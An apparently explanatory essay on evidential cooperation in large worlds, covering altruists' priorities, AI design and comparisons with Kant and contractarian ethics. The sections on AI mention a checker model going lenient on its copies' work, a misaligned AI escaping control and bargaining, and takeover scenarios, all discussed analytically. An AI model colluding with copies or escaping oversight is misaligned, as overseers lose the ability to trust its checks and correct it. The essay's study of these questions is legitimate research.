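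### Moral uncertainty

Mara might also spare the cavern because she isn't sure that beauty is worthless. In his essay on being nice, Tomasik points out that you might have held other people's values if you had grown up differently, and that you might still adopt them after hearing new arguments or having new experiences. What others believe is also some evidence of what you would believe if you were better informed. He treats this as an additional reason for kindness and doesn't think the case for cooperation depends on it.

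One way to act under moral uncertainty is to weight each moral view's recommendations by how credible you find that view, as in the earlier proposal for hedging between decision theories. Suppose Mara gives a 5% probability to the view that the crystals matter, and on that view sparing them is worth 100. If the two views' values are comparable, she should spare the crystals, because doing so is worth 5 in expectation and she gives up about 1.

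Suppose she becomes certain on further reflection that the crystals don't matter. Moral uncertainty no longer gives her any reason to spare them. But if sparing them still makes a distant art lover five percentage points more likely to provide help worth 100 to her, ECL gives her the same reason as before. Because agents who hold a value she rejects may be helping her, ECL still gives her reason to give that value weight.

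Moral uncertainty can also support an action that ECL does not. Suppose Mara still gives the crystals a 5% chance of mattering, but none of the distant agents whose choices are correlated with hers care about crystals. Moral uncertainty gives her a reason to spare the cavern, but ECL gives her no additional reason. To cooperate with those agents, she would do better to look for something else they value.

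Ord also notes that moral trade has a default outcome, which is what would happen without a deal, while moral uncertainty has none. Either side of a trade can refuse an offer that would leave it worse off than the default. But if Mara finds a view only 1% credible, that view may be outweighed in every decision she makes, and no one can withdraw from the arrangement on its behalf. ECL is closer to trade in this respect, since an agent who expects to lose by the compromise has a reason to leave it.

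An agent can take account of both considerations. If Mara is unsure what matters, the values she brings to the compromise are a mixture of the views she finds credible, and distant agents who want to help her would have to promote that mixture. If they are also unsure, she has to consider the other views they find credible as well as the one they find most convincing.

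## What would it change in the priorities of altruists?

Suppose an altruist who accepts ECL can fund one of two projects. The first adds 10 to her own values and nothing to anybody else's. The second adds 4 to her own values and 15 to values that only other cooperators hold. The second project therefore does 6 less for her own values and 15 more for the others. In a large world with two equally large groups, choosing it is worthwhile only if her correlation with agents who share her values is less than 2.5 times (15/6) her correlation with agents who don't.

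She gets the same answer if she adds up all the benefits, counting a unit for the others as 1 divided by that ratio.

| Ratio of correlations | Weight on others' values | Value of the first project | Value of the second project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 19 |
| 2.5 | 0.4 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 10 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 10 | 4.15 |

At a ratio of 1, the second project is nearly twice as good as the first. At a ratio of 100, it is less than half as good, and she would have to give the others more than 600 to justify giving up 6. A ratio that high is possible if DiGiovanni is right that we correlate much more with agents who share our values. Nobody knows the ratio, so the most useful advice still holds when the weight on others' values is small.

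### Campaigns that cancel out

Many altruists try to persuade others to share their values. Oesterheld argues that cooperators should do less of this when it comes at the expense of one another's values. Suppose you care more about suffering than most people do, and your civilisation's concern for suffering is about average among cooperators. If you campaign for people to care more about suffering and less about nature or happiness, that is evidence that agents elsewhere who care less than average about suffering are campaigning in the opposite direction, which offsets what you achieve.

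Finnveden's *Implications of ECL* describes a similar choice between fighting a rival faction and funding something both factions want. Suppose, for example, that a campaign adds 5 to your faction's values and takes 5 from the other's, while a shared project adds 3 to each. If you campaign here and a supporter of the other faction campaigns on a distant planet, the effects cancel. If you both fund the shared project, each faction gains 6. When you switch from campaigning to the shared project, your faction loses 2 and the other gains 8, so with equally large factions you should switch if the ratio of correlations is below 4.

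That is a better bargain than the second project above, because ending a hostile campaign spares the other side a loss as well as freeing up money. But it still fails at a ratio of 10. Finnveden also doubts that the argument matters much in practice, because he doesn't see the power struggles that could shape the future as contests between universe-wide values. He thinks it matters mainly for people intent on spreading a particular value system or gaining power for impartial ends.

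Oesterheld makes an exception for civilisations whose values are far from the average among cooperators. All cooperators may gain if each pulls her own civilisation towards that average. He gives utilitarians as an example of an extreme, because they care only about welfare while most cooperators presumably care about many other things too. He admits that he doesn't know what those other things are or how much they should count.

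### Which values to promote instead

Spreading some moral views benefits a wide range of cooperators. Oesterheld suggests encouraging people to care less about their own nation, race or species for its own sake, because distant agents have no reason to share these attachments.

Oesterheld develops this idea using the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's division of morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Liberals mostly care about the first two, while conservatives care about all five. Conservatives in different societies may value loyalty equally, but they are loyal to different groups. Making people here more loyal to their leaders therefore does nothing for a distant conservative, who might even dislike those leaders. Oesterheld concludes that cooperators should promote care and fairness. He allows for some exceptions, such as a wish to leave nature untouched, which could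 extend to other planets.

Evidential cooperation in large worlds gives altruists a good reason not to spend resources promoting their own group. It gives them a weaker reason to promote care and fairness, because that also requires evidence that distant cooperators want more of both.

Oesterheld also favours moral pluralism, or giving weight to several kinds of value. He is mainly a utilitarian and sympathises with people who adopt a single ethical theory, but if some people care only about welfare and others only about duty, they miss opportunities to gain from compromise. He would also encourage people to pay more attention to consequences, even though many cooperators may not be consequentialists in their own lives. A distant agent who wants less crime or more kindness here benefits more from people who try to achieve as much as possible than from people who give to ineffective charities.

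Oesterheld argues for promoting moral reflection because most agents probably want others to act on carefully considered values. For example, he is unsure how much the suffering of insects matters and would benefit if more people thought about it. However, some people may support moral debate only because they expect their side to win, and might stop supporting it if they learned that their side would lose. Discussion can also push people's views further apart, and Oesterheld leaves it to future research whether it would bring human values closer to the compromise.

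A simpler approach would be to promote preference utilitarianism, the view that we should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible. The compromise resembles this view but counts only cooperators and usually gives more weight to those with more power. Preference utilitarians might count every animal with preferences and would normally object to giving a billionaire more weight than a beggar. They would also have no reason to study ECL or spread it. Oesterheld doesn't consider promoting their view a top priority.

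### Making peace between other people

If two groups on Earth are in conflict and both have sympathisers among distant cooperators, you can help those cooperators by getting the two groups to work together. Neither group has to know anything about ECL. Oesterheld illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2 and 2 | 0 and 3 |
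| Player 1 defects | 3 and 0 | 1 and 1 |

The payoffs add up to 4 if both players cooperate, 3 if only one does, and 2 if neither does. An outsider who gives both players' values equal weight therefore has a reason to persuade either of them to cooperate, even if she doesn't care about the dispute herself. (In some other prisoner's dilemmas, the total is lower when one player cooperates alone than when both defect, so persuading only one of them would do harm.)

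If player 1 accepts ECL and player 2 doesn't, player 1 may still have a reason to cooperate. Whatever player 2 does, player 1 loses 1 by cooperating and player 2 gains 2. If player 1 gives both players' values equal weight, he should cooperate in a single round. In a repeated game, cooperating unconditionally would let player 2 defect every time, so player 1 might sometimes have to punish defection.

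The outsider's reason to mediate depends less on the dispute about correlation than player 1's reason to cooperate does. Player 1 should cooperate only if he gives player 2's values at least half the weight of his own. The outsider gives up only the effort of mediating, so she may have reason to mediate even if she gives both players' values a weight of 0.01, as long as mediating is easy and the benefits are large.

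Mediation can still harm a third party. Oesterheld imagines that the survivors of a nuclear war develop values that many distant cooperators share. Peace between the nuclear powers would then be bad for those cooperators. He doesn't find this plausible, because it depends on a long series of unlikely assumptions.

He also considers giving people more power to pursue their goals, for example by sharing knowledge with them. This helps distant cooperators if those people's goals are typical of what cooperators want. He doubts it will often be one of the best options.

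### Rules for people with limited time

Nobody can calculate the full compromise, so Gloor proposes simpler rules in CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*. He presents them as a starting point for discussion and doesn't claim that people should already follow them. His simplest rule, much like Tomasik's, is to help other cooperators when it takes little sacrifice and not to harm their values for a small gain.

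He also sketches a more ambitious procedure. You would consider only value systems that people on Earth hold, and weight each by the number and influence of its supporters who are interested in ECL. You would then make these weights more equal, to correct for accidents such as who heard of the idea first. Next, you would ask each value system's supporters which projects they consider most valuable, change or drop projects that harm other cooperators, and give extra weight to value systems that lose a lot from these changes. Finally, you would choose the project for which you have the greatest comparative advantage relative to other cooperators.

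Since nobody has time to study every value system, Gloor suggests choosing partly at random which unfamiliar ones to investigate. He proposes spending an hour each month thinking about how to help one chosen at random.

Gloor argues that it isn't arbitrary to consider only values found on Earth, because distant cooperators who follow the same rule will help the value systems they know, and we are in the best position to help the ones we know. Comparing three value systems also takes much less time than comparing three hundred, and including more of them leaves each with a smaller share of the help. The people on Earth whose values you serve don't have to be correlated with you, because the return comes from similar agents elsewhere.

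Gloor distinguishes between projects that several value systems favour and projects that you are unusually well placed to carry out for somebody else. Shared projects are safer because they usually serve your own values too, but people can often agree on them without ECL. Projects chosen by comparative advantage could produce larger gains, but they might be useless or even harmful by your own standards. *Universes can specialize*, a post by Zach Stein-Perlman (2026), applies comparative advantage to whole universes and proposes that each should produce the goods it is best placed to produce.

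Focusing on popular projects risks neglecting unusual values. Suppose a woman whose values are hard to serve works on a popular project that does nothing for them, trusting that someone better placed will serve them. If she never checks whether she is well placed to help some other neglected value system, she has little reason to expect similar agents to check whether they can help hers. Gloor therefore warns against simply labelling a cause "good for" ECL, because a project can benefit the compromise overall while the people who choose it neglect the same minority every time.

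### What would suffering reducers give up, and what would they get?

Finnveden thinks ECL matters most for two groups of longtermists (people who prioritize the long-term future). "Upside-focused" longtermists mainly try to bring about a very good future, and "downside-focused" ones mainly try to prevent very bad outcomes, usually involving suffering. Both groups care about what happens throughout the universe, but they work on different things. Some people in each group have also thought about ECL in similar ways, which he considers a reason to trust this argument more than most.

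He recommends that the two groups take opportunities to do a lot for each other and avoid serving their own values in ways that are very bad by the other group's values. They should also choose their work somewhat less by what they value and somewhat more by what they are good at.

He is unsure how far to take this, because shared values may or may not make one person's decision better evidence about another's. Taking both possibilities into account, he thinks his decisions are at least 10% as much evidence about people who don't share his values as about people who do. He should therefore care at least 10% as much about their values as about his own.

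If Mara, the suffering reducer, gave upside-focused values a weight of 10%, she would have to make limited concessions to them. She should turn down a project that reduces suffering by 5 if it would set those values back by more than 50. If she could achieve 3 in her usual work or 36 for upside-focused values, she should change jobs, because the 36 counts as 3.6. In return, she could expect more upside-focused people elsewhere to turn down projects that would cause a lot of suffering, and more of those who are especially good at reducing suffering to work on it. At a weight of 1%, she should keep her job, and could go ahead with the first project unless it set upside-focused values back by more than 500.

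Mara might also have to help prevent human extinction, which Oesterheld lists with war, suffering and premature death among the outcomes that almost all value systems consider bad. Someone who cares only about suffering values human survival only for its effects on suffering. But she could expect other cooperators to put more effort into preventing suffering, which they also consider bad. If her concern about suffering is much more common in the universe than any particular idea of a good future, as Finnveden suggests it might be, the compromise will already favour it.

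### Extinction and distant civilisations

ECL could also make preventing extinction slightly less important to upside-focused people. If humanity died out, other civilisations might eventually settle some of the space we would have settled. The more weight we give to their values, the smaller the loss would be.

Finnveden estimates that only about a third of the space we could reach first would stay empty if we never reached it. If there is also a one-third chance that intelligent life fails to evolve again on Earth, the expected empty space falls to about a tenth. Someone who went from not caring about alien values at all to caring about them as much as her own might therefore value preventing extinction about a tenth as much as before. But Finnveden would be surprised if ECL gave a random alien civilisation's values more than half the weight of our own. Preventing extinction from causes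 other than AI would then keep at least half its value, so he calls this a minor implication.

He expects a larger effect on projects that broadly benefit distant civilisations, such as influencing how our descendants treat them. Dividing his earlier formula for the weight of a random civilisation's values, f + (1 − f) × r, by the overlap f shows how much ECL increases the importance of helping such a civilisation:

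| Overlap in values, f | Relative correlation, r | Increase due to ECL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 1.3 times |
| 0.18 | 1/3 | 2.5 times |
| 0.05 | 1/3 | 7.3 times |
| 0.18 | 0.01 | 1.05 times |

The middle row uses Finnveden's own guesses, an overlap of 0.18 and a relative correlation of 1/3. ECL makes the most difference to people who would otherwise care very little about distant civilisations. If r is as low as sceptics fear, it makes hardly any difference. Finnveden suspects further thought would lead him to a figure between 1.5 and 10. He doesn't say here how important these projects were to begin with. If a project was a hundred times less valuable than the best alternative, even a tenfold increase in its value wouldn't make it a priority.

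### The case for changing nothing

Buhler argues that correlations between agents' decisions are so fragile that ECL shouldn't change anyone's choice of cause. In his example, Alice wants to reduce suffering. She would have to find out what values the agents correlated with her hold, how common each set of values is among them, and what she could do to help. He doubts that she could discover any of this with reasonable effort.

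He also doesn't think she should look for easy opportunities to help. There are many more ways to promote something that no correlated agent wants than to promote something they do want, so if she guesses, she is more likely to give something up for nothing than to benefit from an exchange. He concludes that she should carry on as before, and that researching and promoting ECL is not a priority.

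This is a strong objection to the more ambitious advice, such as changing careers to serve a value system you don't share. It is weaker against small favours, because the altruist loses little by guessing wrong. Many of those favours are also worth doing for Tomasik's ordinary reasons, in which case ECL isn't what changed the altruist's priorities.

Buhler later became more sceptical about estimating such effects at all. Looking back on his essay, he said that in 2023 he was still enthusiastic about other speculative projects that rested on seemingly arbitrary best guesses. Finnveden averages over his uncertainty to arrive at a weight of at least 10%. If Buhler's doubts are right, there may be no good reason to choose 10% over 1% or 50%, and the average means very little. But those doubts would count against many attempts to influence the distant future, and wouldn't give Alice a particular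 reason to trust her original plan.

### Waiting and finding out more

Some of the recommendations don't require us to know what distant agents want. Oesterheld points out that we can help other cooperators by making our descendants more likely to learn about those cooperators' values and act on them. Finnveden also prefers to leave most questions about humanity's long-term goals to future people, who will know more and be closer to deciding how to use the universe's resources. He would concentrate on avoiding mistakes they couldn't undo, such as rash commitments. This is why much of the practical interest in ECL concerns AI, and *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* treats making AI systems cooperative towards other values as ECL's main practical implication.

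For now, Oesterheld thinks small groups of cooperators should perhaps spread the idea before trying to help other value systems directly. Someone who persuades two others to cooperate achieves more through them than she could by cooperating alone. But spreading the idea is worthwhile only if the argument for ECL is sound and the new cooperators can find something useful to do.

The choice between the two projects at the start of this section gives a rough idea of what research could be worth. Suppose the altruist thinks the ratio of correlations is equally likely to be 1 or 100, and is unsure only about her correlation with agents who have other values. The average weight on their values is then about 0.5, which makes the second project worth about 11.6 and the first worth 10. If she learned the ratio before choosing, she would get 19 half the time and 10 the other half, or 14.5 on average.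 Knowing the ratio would therefore be worth about 2.9, a quarter of the value of the second project. Research would be worth less if it only made her slightly more confident.

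## What would it change in the design of advanced AI?

AI systems may eventually do much of the research that would help the altruist choose between her two projects. They may also control far more resources than she does, so supporters of ECL think its practical importance depends mostly on whether powerful AI systems will take it into account.

Suppose an altruist can direct one unit of resources today, while a future AI system will control a million. If the system accepts ECL, it will spend 1% of them, or 10,000 units, on other cooperators' values. If she makes the system 0.1 percentage points more likely to accept ECL, she adds 10 units in expectation, ten times what she could give directly. These numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that anyone can shift the probability by even that much, but this reasoning explains the interest in AI.

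Nguyen and Aldred argue in *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* that trying to make AI systems cooperative is itself a form of cooperation. Not every civilisation that tries will succeed, but all of them will benefit from those that do. Suppose our trying is evidence that a thousand more civilisations with other values are trying too, each with a 10% chance of success. We can then expect about a hundred more cooperative AI systems elsewhere, even if our own turns out to have no interest in ECL. The attempt has to be sincere, as with any other help under ECL.

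### Building in the compromise or leaving it to the system

Oesterheld considers two ways to get an AI system to cooperate. Its designers could give it compromise values directly, or make sure it can reach ECL through its own sound reasoning.

If developers give an advanced AI compromise values, they have to choose weights for value systems they have never observed, and their mistakes may be hard to correct. In the earlier example of the altruist with two projects, if she builds a system that permanently gives other cooperators' values half the weight of her own, it will choose the second project. If her correlation with agents who share her values later turns out to be a hundred times her correlation with the others, that project is worth only 4.15 to her, while the first would have been worth 10. A system that had worked out the weight for itself could change it.

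The second route requires less knowledge of distant agents' values but more confidence in the system's reasoning. The system has to care about distant regions and accept a decision theory that supports cooperation with agents it can't affect.

It may also matter when a system settles on a way of making decisions. If Finnveden is right about what evidential agents would commit to, a system that rewrote its own decision procedure would keep its existing partners but wouldn't acquire new ones. He adds that it would still look for better evidence about who those partners were, so it could correct its early guesses.

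A third option is to keep the question open, as Finnveden would with most questions about humanity's long-term goals. He suggests it might be good to keep early AI systems from thinking about these topics until they and we are more competent, because rash commitments or harmful information could do lasting damage in the meantime.

### Can it wait?

A reader of *Cooperating with aliens and distant AGIs*, the introduction by Nguyen, Aldred and Wasil, asked why we shouldn't leave the whole subject to future AI systems or future people. In their list of replies to objections, Nguyen and Aldred describe three situations in which there may be no later opportunity:

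- We build a powerful AI system with goals we didn't intend, and can no longer change how it reasons.
- We keep control, but the people in charge don't want their AI system to consider ECL.
- The system shares our values but makes grave errors when it thinks about ECL, because nothing in its training resembled the subject.

They add that the argument is most plausible if views on decision theory don't converge. If every sufficiently capable reasoner ends up with the same view, what we do this decade won't change the result. They also think we might have to make some commitments early, in case our correlation with other agents weakens as we learn more.

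Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, objected in the comments to the obvious way of making AI systems cooperate, which is to give them a decision theory that is likely to recommend it. Decision theory has many open problems, and he doesn't expect people to solve them in time to trust an AI system that uses a theory they chose with decisions as consequential as whether and how to engage in ECL. He would rather try to make AI systems philosophically competent and let them solve decision theory first.

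Even people who agree that one should cooperate with a copy of oneself disagree about what their decision theories imply. Nguyen and Aldred mention an argument by Sylvester Kollin that functional decision theory may not recommend the broad cooperation its supporters want. A designer who built functional decision theory into an AI to make it practice ECL might therefore fail.

Nguyen agreed with much of what Dai said, and wrote that her lack of excitement about existing proposals was one reason she wasn't working on ECL full time. She also suggested that we might be more confident about how a system should act in particular problems than about any complete theory. A problem by the philosopher Arif Ahmed shows how a system could be tested this way. You must take one of two bets on the claim that the past was such as to cause you to take Bet 2.

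| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Bet 2 | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

Bet 1 pays more in both columns, and your choice has no effect on the past, so Ahmed argues that a causal decision theorist must take it. But anyone who takes Bet 1 should be confident that the claim is false and that she has lost a dollar, while anyone who takes Bet 2 should expect to win one. Designers could check that a system takes Bet 2 even if the rest of decision theory remains unsettled. However, the philosopher James Joyce has questioned whether choosing between the bets is a genuine decision problem. A system could also take Bet 2 and still see no connection between its choices and those of distant agents with other values.

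Dai's proposal works best if people keep control of their AI systems, because they then have time to wait. It helps less in the first of Nguyen and Aldred's situations, where a system that nobody can correct may never become philosophically competent, or may not care what competent philosophers would conclude. However, Nguyen and Aldred's argument is strongest if capable reasoners don't converge on one view of decision theory, and in that case we have less reason to trust the view we would be building in. We should then also expect fewer distant agents to reason as we do, which would reduce what we could gain from ECL.

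### Benefiting distant civilisations through AI

Finnveden looks for changes to AI systems that would be worth making even if the systems turn out to be misaligned, with values very different from those their makers intended. In his essay on benefiting distant civilisations, he considers preventing systems from being spiteful or unwilling to compromise, since either trait would make them worse for anyone they met or whose existence they could infer. Designers could also try to prevent bad early decisions, which are easier to influence than later ones, or to make the system sympathetic to ECL.

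Finnveden's formula for the weight of a random civilisation's values comes from a simple model, which we can extend to include AI systems. Let cᵢ be our correlation with civilisation i, and let vᵢ be how much its values overlap with ours, from 0 to 1. If we benefit our own values by x units, each other civilisation becomes more likely, by cᵢ, to benefit its own values by x, which is worth x × vᵢ to us. If we instead benefit a randomly chosen civilisation by one unit, each becomes more likely to do that, which is worth the average overlap, f. The two options are equally good when

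x × Σ cᵢvᵢ = f × Σ cᵢ.

Without ECL, they would be equally good when x = f. ECL therefore multiplies the importance of benefiting a random civilisation by

Σ cᵢ / Σ cᵢvᵢ.

Civilisations uncorrelated with us drop out of both sums, however many there are. With his guesses for evolved civilisations, this gives the earlier figure of about 2.5.

We can include distant misaligned AIs in the same expression, assuming they are as numerous as evolved civilisations and share none of our values. If we are as strongly correlated with them as with evolved civilisations that don't share our values, the factor rises from 2.5 to about 4.4. If the correlation is only a tenth as strong, the factor rises to about 2.7. The case for making our AI systems considerate therefore doesn't depend much on whether we can cooperate with AI systems elsewhere, but it still depends on our being correlated with evolved agents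 who have other values, which DiGiovanni doubts.

### Do we have reason to help distant AI systems?

Finnveden asks separately whether ECL gives us reason to serve the values of distant misaligned AIs. The argument takes four steps:

1. Some of these AIs care about what happens throughout the universe and are open to ECL.
2. Our decisions are evidence about theirs.
3. We can benefit or harm their values, because we may soon build misaligned AI systems ourselves, and how we build them affects what they will want and do.
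4. So if we benefit the values of distant AIs, we should expect more of them to benefit ours.

He considers the second step more doubtful for distant AIs than for evolved aliens, because AIs' minds and decisions probably differ more from ours. A human developer might be choosing how to train a system whose values she can't fully control, while a distant AI might be choosing what to do with a galaxy. He thinks her choice is less likely to be evidence about the AI's choice than about an alien developer's, though he finds it plausible that he would treat the two cases alike after further reflection. A weak correlation doesn't rule out a deal under his condition for trades between unequal parties, because distant AIs may have far more power to help than we do.

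ECL seems to imply that an AI takeover on Earth would be less bad, because the AI would at least bring about something that distant AIs value. Finnveden calls this effect minor. He would be surprised if ECL gave a random AI's values more than half the weight of our own, and the argument doesn't apply to AIs with no interest in ECL or in the wider universe, which might be many of them. Suppose a future that fully serves our values is worth 100 and an AI takeover is otherwise worth nothing. If the AI's values had half the weight of ours, the loss from a takeover would be 50. If they had a tenth, and only one AI in five was interested in both ECL and the wider universe, the average loss would be 98. ECL therefore gives almost no reason to worry less about losing control of AI.

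We could also try to design AI systems so that, if one turns out misaligned, it successfully pursues something that distant misaligned AIs would approve of. But Finnveden calls this "very gnarly" and finds it hard to tell which changes would help and which would do harm. Aldred expects the values of misaligned AIs to be spread more evenly over all possible values than those of evolved species, so any particular guess at what they value is less likely to please many of them. Finnveden's argument gives us a reason not to disregard an AI system's values merely because they differ from ours, but very little guidance on what to do for such systems.

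An AI that would otherwise kill everyone might, if it accepts ECL, leave humanity a flourishing solar system. Suppose it controls a billion star systems and values them all equally. Sparing ours would reduce what it has by a billionth, so even a slight increase in the help it could expect from distant agents would outweigh that loss. But Finnveden points out that some of those agents would have to prefer that the AI preserve a civilisation like ours over anything else it could do for them with the same star system. An agent who wanted only as much happiness as possible, for example, might prefer that the AI replace us.

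People and AI systems may also have ordinary reasons to make a deal. If a misaligned system had escaped control and had a good chance of taking over, but humanity could still fight back, both might do better by compromising than by fighting. This trade would involve threats and verification, and wouldn't need distant partners.

### How promoting it could backfire

Treutlein notes the worry that promoting this kind of reasoning could worsen other risks from advanced AI. An inclination to cooperate with similar reasoners isn't always desirable. For example, people who use one AI system to check another's work don't want the checker to be lenient on the grounds that its own choice is evidence about what its copies will do.

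Work on ECL could also make us less likely to give AI systems the values we intend, as Nguyen and Aldred acknowledge. Suppose we have an even chance of success, a future with the intended values is worth 100, and one with a misaligned system is worth 5 if the system accepts ECL and nothing if it doesn't. Making a misaligned system 20 percentage points more likely to accept ECL is then worth 0.5 × 0.2 × 5 = 0.5. Reducing the chance of success by half a percentage point would lose about as much.

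Finnveden thinks ECL could discourage rash commitments, which might be a reason to spread knowledge of it. But he also thinks careless study of these questions could make such commitments more likely, because agents make them when they learn things and commit themselves in the wrong order.

### How current language models reason about their copies

Experiments with language models give a little evidence about what AI systems will do by default. In December 2024, Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and colleagues published *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems*. Some of the questions have an uncontroversially correct answer and test whether a model understands the problem. Others ask for the model's view on points that decision theorists dispute. The researchers tested models from several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, on both kinds of question.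 Attitudes varied significantly between models, but more capable models tended to favour EDT.

That result suggests that capable systems might come to accept the reasoning behind ECL without special training, which would make the matter less urgent. But a model's stated attitude is weak evidence of how it will act. A model asked about Newcomb's problem can draw on decades of philosophical writing about it, and may not apply the same ideas to a practical task with the same structure. Its answer also has no practical consequences, and further training may change its attitudes.

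Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, studied behaviour instead. They had four language models play a repeated game in which each player decides how much to contribute to a shared pool. Telling the models that they were playing against themselves, rather than against another AI agent, significantly changed how much they cooperated. But because the game was repeated, the models could respond to each other's earlier contributions, so the change needn't reflect a belief that their choices were correlated.

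Cooperation between copies would be only a first step towards ECL, which requires cooperation between agents who want different things. A closer test would give copies of one model opposing goals, have them play one round of a game without communicating, and compare their choices with those of copies that share a goal.

### Bostrom's cosmic host

Nick Bostrom's *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) recommends a similar restraint for different reasons. He uses "cosmic host" to mean whatever beings have the preferences and agreements that prevail at the scale of the cosmos. According to *What can we say about the cosmic host*, he gives three grounds for thinking a host exists. First, a very large universe probably contains other civilisations with superintelligent AI. Second, if humans create AI that can simulate its ancestors, we are probably living in such a simulation, and the host would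 include whoever runs it. Third, many religious traditions describe powerful supernatural beings.

Bostrom argues that we may have both moral and prudential reasons to build AI that respects the host's norms, rather than insisting that human norms prevail everywhere. His argument doesn't require the host to reason as we do, so it could hold even if our choices were uncorrelated with those of any agent with different values. A causal decision theorist could also accept the prudential part if the host can reward or punish us, as the operators of a simulation could.

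The argument instead has to assume that the host has norms that apply to newcomers like us. But powerful civilisations might disagree with one another, or not care what we build. Even if they have such norms, we don't know what they are, so designers can't simply program an AI system to follow them. They could try to build one that looks for such norms and takes seriously any it finds. As with ECL, this would leave the system to work out what distant beings want.

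## Does it give a reason to be moral?

Bostrom gives separate moral and prudential reasons for respecting a cosmic host, but in ECL the two kinds of reason might partly coincide. If an agent's choices are equally correlated with those of all other cooperators, she best serves her own goals by weighing every cooperator's values impartially, whether she wants less suffering, more art or more staples. Something like impartial ethics would then follow from self-interest and correlation. This would be a significant result, because philosophers have long tried to show that a rational person has reason to be moral whatever she wants.

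### Drescher's derivation

*Good and Real* (Drescher 2006) treats the prisoner's dilemma as a conflict between self-interest and altruism that may be a version of Newcomb's problem. As Clark explains in a review of the same title, the book uses this connection to derive an ethics from enlightened self-interest.

Drescher set out the steps in a 2009 talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*. Suppose you want the universe to have been in a state a billion years ago that leads by physical law to your raising your right hand now. If the universe is deterministic, you need only raise your hand for this to be true. He thinks you have as much choice about that past fact as about your hand, even though you haven't changed the past. He applies the same reasoning to Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma, where, like Hofstadter, he recommends cooperating with an equally rational player.

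Drescher extends the argument to ethics by dropping the assumption that the two players help each other. Your choice whether to help one person may mirror someone else's choice whether to help you. He thinks you should then help even if your benefactor will never hear of it, and even if you know she has already helped you. He compares this to the Golden Rule. His reasoning can require acts that harm your interests, although the choice is still "ultimately grounded in your own goals".

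Once an ordinary evidential decision theorist knows that she has received help, her choice is no longer evidence about whether she receives it, so she loses this evidential reason to help others. Drescher also thinks you should take only one box in Newcomb's problem even when both boxes are transparent and you can see the million dollars. His moral agent therefore has to be updateless, or close to it.

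He assumes perfectly rational players who know each other to be rational, and he knew of no satisfactory treatment of other cases. Under EDT, whether to cooperate depends on the correlation Δ between the players' choices. In his version of the dilemma, two cooperators get $99 each, two defectors get $1 each, and a lone defector gets $100 while the other player gets nothing. Cooperating is better if 99 × Δ is above 1, so a correlation of just over 0.01 is enough. But few moral choices offer such a large gain for such a small sacrifice.

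### Kant's universal law

Immanuel Kant held that you should act only on a maxim, or personal principle, that you could will to become a universal law. Oesterheld recounts that Martin Gardner, one of the twenty friends in Hofstadter's experiment, mentioned this idea but then defected. Gardner had said that to maximise his satisfaction he would cooperate and hope that others did the same, "by the Kantian imperative".

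Kant's test and ECL both favour cooperating with copies, but they differ when the other players' choices are unrelated to yours. If the other nineteen players in the donation game toss coins, a Kantian can still ask which answer she could will for everyone, and send C. A player following ECL should send D, because C would lose her $5 and get her nothing. Kant also thought that moral duties bind people regardless of what they want, whereas under ECL a cooperator who stopped caring about distant regions would have no reason to continue.

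A familiar objection to Kant is that almost any act passes his test if it is described narrowly enough. A man who breaks a promise to his brother on a rainy Tuesday might will that everyone break promises in exactly those circumstances. Kantians can reply that his maxim must be the principle he actually acts on, which is probably to break promises when it suits him. ECL supports the same requirement for a different reason. Your choice is evidence about what other agents do only to the extent that they share your reasoning, which is why Dennis gained nothing from a rule that named him. But a cooperator has to estimate how many agents share her reasoning, and how closely, which Kant's test doesn't require.

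The economist John Roemer turned Kant's idea into a rule for games. When the players are in identical positions, each chooses the act she would like everyone to choose. *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (2020) compares this with superrationality. Both kinds of player consider only outcomes in which everyone acts alike. A superrational player does this because she expects equally rational players to reach her conclusion, and that expectation requires strong assumptions about their rationality. Roemer's player follows Kant's imperative and sets aside what the others might do instead.

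Suppose two people contribute to a shared project. Each unit contributed is worth 1 to each of them, and contributing x units costs the contributor x²/2. Someone who takes the other's contribution as fixed gives 1 unit, and if both do this, each ends up with 1.5. Roemer's player gives 2 units, because that is the best amount for each if both give the same, and each then ends up with 2. An evidential player who expects the other to give Δ more units for every extra unit she gives should give 1 + Δ. She behaves like Roemer's player if Δ is 1 and like an ordinary self-interested player if it is 0. If DiGiovanni is right that we correlate only weakly with agents who have other values, her conduct in a large world will hardly resemble Kantian morality.

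### Gauthier's bargain and Harsanyi's veil

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) also starts from self-interest. He argued that moral rules are the terms of a bargain that rational people would accept because each gains when everyone keeps to it. He thought it rational to become a "constrained maximiser", who keeps such bargains with others disposed to keep them. This only works if people can to some extent recognise one another's dispositions; otherwise cheats would do better. Distant agents can't observe each other, so ECL relies on correlation instead.

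Morris (1988), in *The Relation between Self-Interest and Justice in Contractarian Ethics*, expected Gauthier's appeal to self-interest to attract much criticism, since people's most admirable behaviour is not self-interested. ECL avoids part of this criticism, because the goals it starts from can be generous. Gauthier also accepted that a morality based on mutual benefit doesn't cover people with nothing to offer. ECL includes such people, since players on the donation ladder give to someone who can never do anything for them.

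Harsanyi reached impartiality by asking which arrangement you would prefer if you had an equal chance of being anyone affected by it. If you maximise expected utility, you will choose the arrangement with the highest average. Consider ten people, nine of whom are cooperators, and two policies:

| | Utility of each cooperator | Utility of the tenth person | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 10 | 0 | 9 |
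| Policy B | 9 | 15 | 9.6 |

Behind Harsanyi's veil of ignorance, you would choose B because you might turn out to be the tenth person. But the cooperators know they are cooperators, so if they care only about themselves, they will choose A.

### A contract or a kind of utilitarianism?

The compromise among cooperators resembles preference utilitarianism, except that it leaves out non-cooperators and gives more weight to the powerful. In CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, Gloor describes an ideal procedure that first weights value systems by how common and influential they are, then adjusts the weights until everyone gains enough to have a reason to join. The second step fits a contract but not utilitarianism, which doesn't require that each person gain enough to stay.

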